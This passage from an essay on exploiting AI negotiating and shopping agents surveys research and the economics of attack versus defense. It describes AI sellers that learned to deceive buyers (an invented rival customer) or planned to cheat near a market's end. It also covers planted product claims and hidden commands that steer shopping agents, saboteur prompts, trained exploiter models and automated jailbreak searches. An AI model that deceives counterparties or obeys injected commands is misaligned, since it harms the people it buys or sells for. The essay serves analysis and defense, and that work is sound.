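| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Against GPT-5.6-Terra, the small trained seller did better than either of the large models. Against Claude Sonnet 5, it did no better than before training and much worse than the large models. Fragments of code appeared in 92% of its messages, and it often repeated the same refusal until time ran out. A generally skilled negotiator would be unlikely to behave this way, so these results are the experiments' clearest evidence of a cheap, narrow exploit.

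The seller had trained only against earlier GPT models, so the weakness it learned to exploit apparently carried over to a newer one. But Tabacof and Joglekar trained this seller only once and tested it on one buyer from each company, so they can't tell whether GPT models in general share the weakness or only these do.

Negotiation is not always zero-sum, because the two sides may care about different terms. Like the market maker that helped a TWAP program, a trained seller can earn more without taking it all from the buyer. These are the changes compared with the same model before training, in negotiations that both versions completed:

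| Seller's parameters | Learning rate | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | Standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion | Standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 12 billion | Three times | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion | Three times | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
| 2.3 billion | Ten times | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 |

All of the narrow exploiter's gain came from the buyer. At three times the standard rate, the larger sellers found contracts worth more in total, although buyers still lost some of their share.

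Training against a fixed opponent doesn't always produce a gain like this. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first taught Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate recorded negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1 then recovered the lost deals but gave up some of the extra surplus. The researchers attribute that loss to the reward, which gave the models too little reason to walk away from bad deals.

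### Strong bargainers and the first offer

Before training their own models, Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five large models, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every model. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost and took 77% of the surplus on average. The other models opened at about twice their cost. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 12% of the surplus when it bought from o3.

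In some negotiations the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's budget, so any deal would leave at least one side with a loss. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. No other buyer caused losses in more than 0.4% of cases on average. Nobody had trained o3 against these sellers, so its results are evidence of stronger bargaining in general. They also show that some models will sell at a loss under pressure. A purpose-built exploiter could look for this flaw.

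High or low opening offers work partly because language models follow them too closely. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that agents could work out what the other side wanted but rarely used this to their advantage, and that their final deals depended heavily on the opening offer. The buyer that offered $10 for cologne may therefore have learned to exploit a weakness that many models share. This would explain why its advantage carried over to GPT-5.4, much as the ring attack worked on other Go programs.

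Other experiments point to general bargaining skill. *Advancing AI Negotiations* describes an MIT-led competition in which people repeatedly refined prompts for negotiating agents, whereas training an exploiter changes the model itself. The agents played about 120,000 negotiations across several scenarios. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a trained seller took more surplus than leading models and kept its advantage with unfamiliar buyer styles and budgets. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had untrained agents bargain over real consumer products. Liu's team cites it as evidence that larger models often bargain better, but that agents sometimes exceed their budgets.

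### What a simple program can do

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), purpose-built statistical agents captured more surplus in a bargaining game than either people or agents based on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o agents tended to make concessions so that others would accept their proposals. The comparison doesn't show that the statistical agents had found a flaw specific to GPT-4o.

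In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers based on three small OpenAI models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, despite instructions to keep it secret. A simple scripted buyer could wait for that number and then offer it.

A program might also gain just by answering quickly, without any training or negotiating skill. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Every model they tested strongly favored the first proposal it received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

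When the shopping agents got 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal, Hua and colleagues suspect that agents that talk to more unsuitable businesses are more likely to receive a bad offer first.

Nobody knows how much of a trained seller's gain a script could match. Tabacof and Joglekar suggest testing a seller that names one fixed offer and waits for the buyer to accept, but did not run the test.

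A negotiator that does well one-on-one may also fail in a market. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a policy trained only on isolated negotiations made far fewer deals once rivals competed for the same customers. An exploiter that wins by refusing to compromise could lose deals in the same way if its victim can buy elsewhere.

### Sellers that mislead

A seller can also get a shopping agent to overpay by writing a misleading product page. *AgentLAB* (2026) describes an agent that had to buy a shirt cheaply. After reading planted claims such as "Athletes choose premium", it chose one for $49.99, although the lowest price it had seen was $13.71. Across these attacks, the agents typically chose options that cost two to three times as much. A seller can plant such claims without knowing how a particular agent negotiates, and similar claims might persuade a human shopper.

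Bansal's team at Microsoft tried several kinds of manipulation in their simulated market, including fake awards, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. In business descriptions, they also hid commands telling shopping agents which restaurant to choose. Hidden commands are closer to the attacks on safeguards in the previous section, because they target how language models process text. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulated a second-hand market and instructed some sellers to list goods they didn't own and to press buyers to confirm a purchase before delivery.

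An attacker can refine its deception against a particular group of agents. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) tested six versions of a prompt for saboteurs in a simulated market. The first two had little effect because honest agents trusted the public record of trades more than unsupported claims. The most effective version reduced the honest agents' benefit by 13.3%. It had saboteurs cite real trades, invent bad motives for them and waste the other agents' time with bait offers. But the saboteurs used the same underlying model as the honest agents, and the figure measures damage rather than the attackers' profit.

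Training an agent for profit can also lead it to mislead without being told to. *EvoEmo* (2025) reports that sellers optimized only for price began to pressure buyers and use mild deception, such as inventing another interested customer. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), every seller in a market that relied on reputation planned to cheat near the end, when a bad rating would no longer matter. That study measured the sellers' intentions, so it doesn't show how much buyers would lose.

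### The cost of an exploit and of a stubborn reply

Training the narrow seller took 7,168 negotiations and required only black-box access. Tabacof and Joglekar did not measure the cost of training, but they report that a test negotiation between two leading models cost 6.9 cents on average. At that price, 7,168 negotiations would cost about $500. The total might be lower because the attacker pays for only the buyer's side of each training negotiation, but the attacker also has to pay for the processors that train the seller.

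An attacker who saved $26 on every purchase, as the trained buyer did on the cologne, would recover the $500 after 20 purchases. All of these experiments used simulated deals, so they don't show how much deployed agents lose. A company may find such an exploit hard to notice, because it would appear as slightly worse prices across many deals.

A repair that is easy to write can still be expensive to use. Liu's team added a short paragraph to the seller's instructions telling it to refuse almost every offer. The table shows the share of the surplus the seller then kept, counting failed negotiations as zero. The shares are approximate because they are calculated from reported results that do not fully agree.

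| Seller's instructions | Deals with trained buyer | Seller's share | Deals with GPT-5.4 | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 15% | 92% | 52% |
| Stubborn | 40% | 30% | 7% | 5% |

With stubborn instructions, the seller earned twice as much from the trained buyer but lost nearly all the sales it had been making to GPT-5.4. If every customer used one of these two buyers and their purchases were similar in value, the stubborn instructions would increase the seller's total earnings only when more than three quarters of customers used the trained buyer.

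## When frequent updates or costly searches remove the attacker's advantage

A company could update its negotiating agent so often that nobody has time to profit from an exploit, instead of making the agent stubborn with every customer. The agent would not need to be flawless. Gaynor argues in *The worst truism in information security* that defenders win when breaking into a system costs more than it earns.

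### A break-even rule

Suppose an exploit costs $C$ to find and then earns $g$ a day. The victim's owner updates the victim every $U$ days, and each update has a chance $p$ of closing the exploit. It takes $1/p$ updates on average to close it, so an attacker who starts right after an update can use it for about $U/p$ days. The attack pays if

$$\frac{gU}{p} > C$$

The table uses invented numbers, with an exploit that earns $1,000 a day:

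| Chance that an update closes the exploit | Attack pays if updates are further apart than (exploit costs $50,000) | Same, if the exploit costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 days | 10 days |
| 50% | 25 days | 5 days |
| 25% | 12.5 days | 2.5 days |
| 10% | 5 days | 1 day |

The rule slightly favors the attacker. When an attacker finishes the search at a random time, half the interval between updates has already passed on average, which raises the first figure from 50 days to 100 and the third from 12.5 to about 14. Updates can also close the exploit before the attacker first uses it. With updates every 14 days and a 25% chance of closure at each, a $50,000 exploit should earn $56,000. But if the search takes four weeks, two updates arrive during it, and the exploit has only a 56% chance of surviving both, so its expected earnings drop to $31,500.

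Later exploits may cost less than the first. In Go, for example, retraining an old ring exploiter once took 293 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for the original. Suppose the first exploit costs $50,000, each later one costs $10,000, and each earns $20,000 before an update closes it after 20 days. The attacker loses $30,000 on the first exploit and gains $10,000 on each later one, so it breaks even after the fourth and profits from the fifth onward. An owner who looked only at the first exploit would think that updates every 20 days were more than frequent enough to make attacks unprofitable.

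### What updates cost the owner

Let $K$ be the cost of one update. To make an attack unprofitable, the owner has to update at least every $pC/g$ days, which costs $Kg/(pC)$ a day. If the attacker's gain is the owner's loss, ignoring the exploit costs $g$ a day. Updating is therefore cheaper only if

$$\frac{C}{K} > \frac{1}{p}$$

The left side is the patch-cost ratio. If an update closes the exploit a quarter of the time, finding an exploit has to cost more than four times as much as an update. The owner could then spend up to $12,500 per update if an exploit costs $50,000 to find, but only $2,500 if it costs $10,000. The owner can afford more if several attackers would use the exploit at once, or if the updates are worth making for other reasons.

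Checking a new version can account for much of $K$. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in his 2008 textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*, describes US government security evaluations that took two or three years, so approved products were one or two generations out of date. Another approval process forced hospitals to keep an obsolete, unsafe setup on their PCs. Attackers then used hospital PCs in an early distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic from many machines.

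Updates can also add flaws. Anderson notes that a product's quality levels off if developers remove old bugs as fast as new features introduce others, but they may not. An update may also weaken ordinary performance. The KataGo version with nine repairs, for example, lost 66% of its games against the unrepaired version.

If a repair closes only the known exploit, the attacker can find another with little effort. KataGo learned to beat each ring exploiter but not the next variation. Timber Hill, by contrast, could have removed its robot's flaw by scaling the price changes to the size of each trade. Frequent updates protect a victim much better if each one removes a whole family of exploits.

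### Learners that an opponent can steer

Some agents update themselves after every round, so an attacker has no fixed policy to train against. But an agent that always learns by the same rule is still predictable. The attacker can treat the agent's record of past results as part of the game's state, which makes the attack a single-player problem again.

Researchers study this with "no-regret" learners. A learner's regret is what the best single action would have earned over the whole game minus what the learner earned. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the game goes on. Many common no-regret algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they nearly always choose the action with the best total so far.

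Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, show how a seller can exploit a mean-based buyer. Here is their example in dollars, over 1,200 rounds. The item is worth $1 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $2 in a quarter and $4 in a quarter, and the buyer learns separately for each value. The best fixed price earns the seller $1,200, whether that price is $1, $2 or $4. Instead, the seller gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges $4:

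| Item's value to the buyer | Gain from each free item | Loss from each $4 item | Buyer keeps buying until |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $3 | Round 800 |
| $2 | $2 | $2 | Round 1,200 |
| $4 | $4 | None | Round 1,200 |

The buyer keeps overpaying until its losses cancel its earlier gains. The seller earns $800 in the first 200 paid rounds and another $800 in the last 400, when the buyer buys only half the time. The total of $1,600 is a third more than the seller could earn with the best fixed price. With more bidding options, the seller can take nearly all of the $2,400 the items are worth to the buyer. Even if the buyer never bids more than an item is worth, the seller can earn $1,400 by rejecting $1 bids for the first 400 rounds.

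The $1,600 scheme doesn't always make the buyer worse off. The buyer ends up with a surplus of $600, compared with $1,200, $600 or nothing under the three equally profitable fixed prices.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extend the analysis to two-player games in general. They compare the exploiter's earnings with the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by announcing its strategy in advance and letting the learner choose the best reply. This is one of their games, with a small payoff set to 0.01. Each cell gives the exploiter's payoff and then the learner's:

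| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Exploiter plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is zero. The exploiter would like to play Bottom against Right, but if it announced that it would play Bottom more than half the time, the learner would choose Middle.

Over 1,000 rounds, the exploiter does better by playing Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. After the first half, the learner's totals are 5 for Left, 0 for Right and −500 for Middle. Left falls behind Right after about five rounds of Bottom. Middle would earn the learner a point per round in the second half, but its total doesn't catch up with Right's until the game ends. The learner therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the exploiter earns 2 points in each, an average of 0.99 per round over the whole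 game.

The learner ends with about zero points. It has no regret, because no single action would have earned more over the 1,000 rounds. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) argues on these grounds that such learners are "predictable" but not necessarily "exploitable". The learner would also have earned zero if the exploiter had announced its best strategy. However, it would have earned about 495 more points by switching to Middle in the second half.

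A stricter standard, no swap regret, would detect this mistake. It tests, for each action, whether the learner should have played something else in all the rounds where it chose that action. Deng and colleagues prove that an exploiter can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run against a learner that meets this standard. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner if the two sides' payoffs add up to a constant or the learner has only two actions.

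Go and poker are constant-sum, so this way of steering a learner is a bigger threat to bargaining and trading agents than to Go and poker agents. But the proof doesn't show that KataGo is safe from it, because nobody has shown that periodically retraining a neural network keeps its regret low in a game as large as Go.

Other recent results limit the protection. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that an exploiter's extra earnings may fade very slowly, and that games with private information or several moves in sequence require stronger conditions. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) shows that an exploiter can manipulate two learners together even if neither has swap regret. In its example, both learners are rewarded for matching the exploiter's action, while the exploiter is rewarded when the learners choose different actions.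 The exploiter can keep both learners undecided by alternating between two actions, so they often choose differently.

Steering a learner also requires a search, because the exploiter has to find out roughly how the victim learns and then work out a plan. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies exploiters that receive advice about the learner's algorithm, and notes that working out the plan can take a lot of computation even then. The exploiter may also have to take a loss up front, as the seller did by giving away items for 600 rounds. If the buyer's owner changed the learning rule at round 600, the seller might never recover that loss.

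### Why an attacker may need only one flaw

An owner can also try to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) uses simple arithmetic to explain why this often fails in complex software. Suppose a program has a million bugs, and a tester would take a billion hours on average to find any particular one. The tester would then find a bug of some kind every 1,000 hours on average.

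An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the attacker's bug isn't among them. (The 2001 paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which don't follow from its own inputs. Anderson's textbook has the correct figures.)

Even a much larger testing effort misses bugs. If the defender tests for 100 million hours a year for ten years, it has a 63% chance of finding any particular bug. By then the attacker has found ten bugs, and the defender has missed an average of 3.7 of them. Despite having done 100,000 times as much testing as the attacker, the defender has about a 1% chance of knowing all ten.

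Anderson considers the objection that perhaps only one bug in 100 matters for security. The attacker would then need 100 times as many hours, but still far fewer than the defender. A single repair that removes many bugs at once, or a security-critical part small enough to check completely, is more promising for the defender.

The arithmetic fits language models fairly well, since the UK AI Security Institute's experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. It fits the Oslo robot poorly, because the robot's behavior was simple enough to check. Go is in between. KataGo's known weaknesses are mostly variations on rings, so they are far from independent, but there are enough variations for an attacker to keep finding new ones.

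Testing should at least make the next flaw more expensive to find. Anderson's textbook reports that in large systems, the chance that the $t$-th test fails is about $k/t$, where $k$ is a constant. The time until the next failure therefore grows in proportion to the testing already done. If ten times as much testing raised the cost of an exploit from $50,000 to $500,000, an exploit that earned $1,000 a day would have to last 500 days to break even.

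This works only if attackers use the program much as the testers did. Anderson warns that test results are a poor guide to how a program will perform in a different environment. For example, KataGo's millions of games against itself did little to make the ring attack harder to find.

### When more searching helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the defender can eventually gain the advantage if both sides keep increasing their investment. In their model, a system has $N$ flaws. The attacker makes an effort $A$ and the defender an effort $D$, measured so that one unit finds one flaw. They search independently, so the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

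$$\min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

At first, the attacker benefits more from extra searching because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Later, the defender has found most of them, and few useful ones are left for the attacker. The model assumes that neither side wastes effort on flaws it has already found. The last column below drops that assumption and lets both sides search at random:

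| Effort by each side, with ten flaws | Flaws only the attacker knows, Garfinkel and Dafoe's model | Flaws only the attacker knows, random search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.1 |

Random search follows the same pattern, but the defender needs several times as much effort to benefit. Anderson's example fits this model at an early stage, when the defender has found only 1% of the flaws. If the defender searches for 10 million hours a year, finding half of them would take about 69 years.

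Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this shift from attack to defense:

- A defender who fully covers a point of attack can stop any attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- With less investment, the attacker is likely to find a point that the defender has covered poorly.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and has some success if it succeeds at one.

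KataGo nearly met the first condition, since it usually beat the exploiters it had trained on. After nine rounds of repairs, it was still far from meeting the second. Software that changes often may never meet the second condition, because new versions can add flaws faster than the defender finds them.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition too, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe. If an attacker fires 100 missiles and the defender fires 100 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of stopping its target, about 20 missiles get through. If both sides fire 200, about 40 get through. A filter that checks requests to a language model can have the same problem. If it misses a fixed share of attacks, doubling the number of attempts doubles both the checking required and the number of attacks that succeed. To prevent that increase, the defender would have to improve the filter rather than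 just check more requests.

### Who pays for the search

Someone who finds a flaw may gain more by keeping it secret than by reporting it. Anderson gives the example of a US intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping it secret would let the agency spy on 500 million people in Europe and Japan. The agency would also get credit for its own successful operations, while foreign attacks on Americans might go unnoticed. A trading firm that finds a weakness in a rival's program has a similar reason not to report it.

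A large enough bounty can persuade the finder to report an exploit instead of using it. The exploit in the earlier example cost $50,000 to find and would earn $56,000 if the owner updated every 14 days. A bounty below $50,000 wouldn't cover the search, and one below $56,000 would pay less than using the exploit. Legal risk lowers the $56,000 threshold because reporting the flaw is safer than using it, provided that the owner doesn't punish people for testing.

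Bounties work best when the system has few flaws or when one report leads to a broad repair. In Anderson's example, the owner could buy 10,000 bug reports and still have only a 1% chance of getting the attacker's bug. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss Eric Rescorla's similar argument that defensive searches do little to stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders. They say the most sophisticated study of the question supports him but doesn't settle it.

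Academic researchers have another reason to report the weaknesses they find, because they get credit for publishing them. KataGo's developers benefited from this, but they couldn't choose when the next attack would arrive or which weakness it would target. An in-house team can search for weaknesses before release, with full access to the program. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, but the exploiters used 75% of the league's compute.

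Hiring outsiders doesn't guarantee a serious search. Anderson describes companies that paid for security evaluations of their own products, which gave them a reason to choose the most lenient evaluator. NASA did better with software for crewed spacecraft by hiring a competitor of the company that built the system and tying the competitor's pay to the number of bugs it found.

### Automated search

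Automated tools let both sides search for flaws with fewer resources. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this has the same effect as more effort by both, so better tools should help attackers first and defenders later. However, two sides that use similar tools may find the same flaws. If each independently finds five of ten flaws, the attacker has, on average, 2.5 that the defender doesn't know about. If both find the same five, the attacker has none left to exploit, provided the defender finds and repairs them first.

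In FAR.AI's 2026 tests, an automated search for a universal jailbreak cost an estimated $58 against the least protected language model and at least 240 times as much against the two best protected. Good safeguards can therefore make even an automated search expensive.

Cheaper searches also mean an owner has to update more often. If automation cut the cost of the $50,000 exploit to $5,000, and each update had a 25% chance of closing it, the owner would have to update at least every 30 hours to make the attack unprofitable. At that pace, accepting the losses would be cheaper if each update cost more than $1,250. An owner who has to pay people to revalidate every version may not be able to update that often within that budget, even with the same search tools as the attacker. Running those tools before release would help more, because the attacker would then have to pay to find exploits the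 owner had not already found and fixed.
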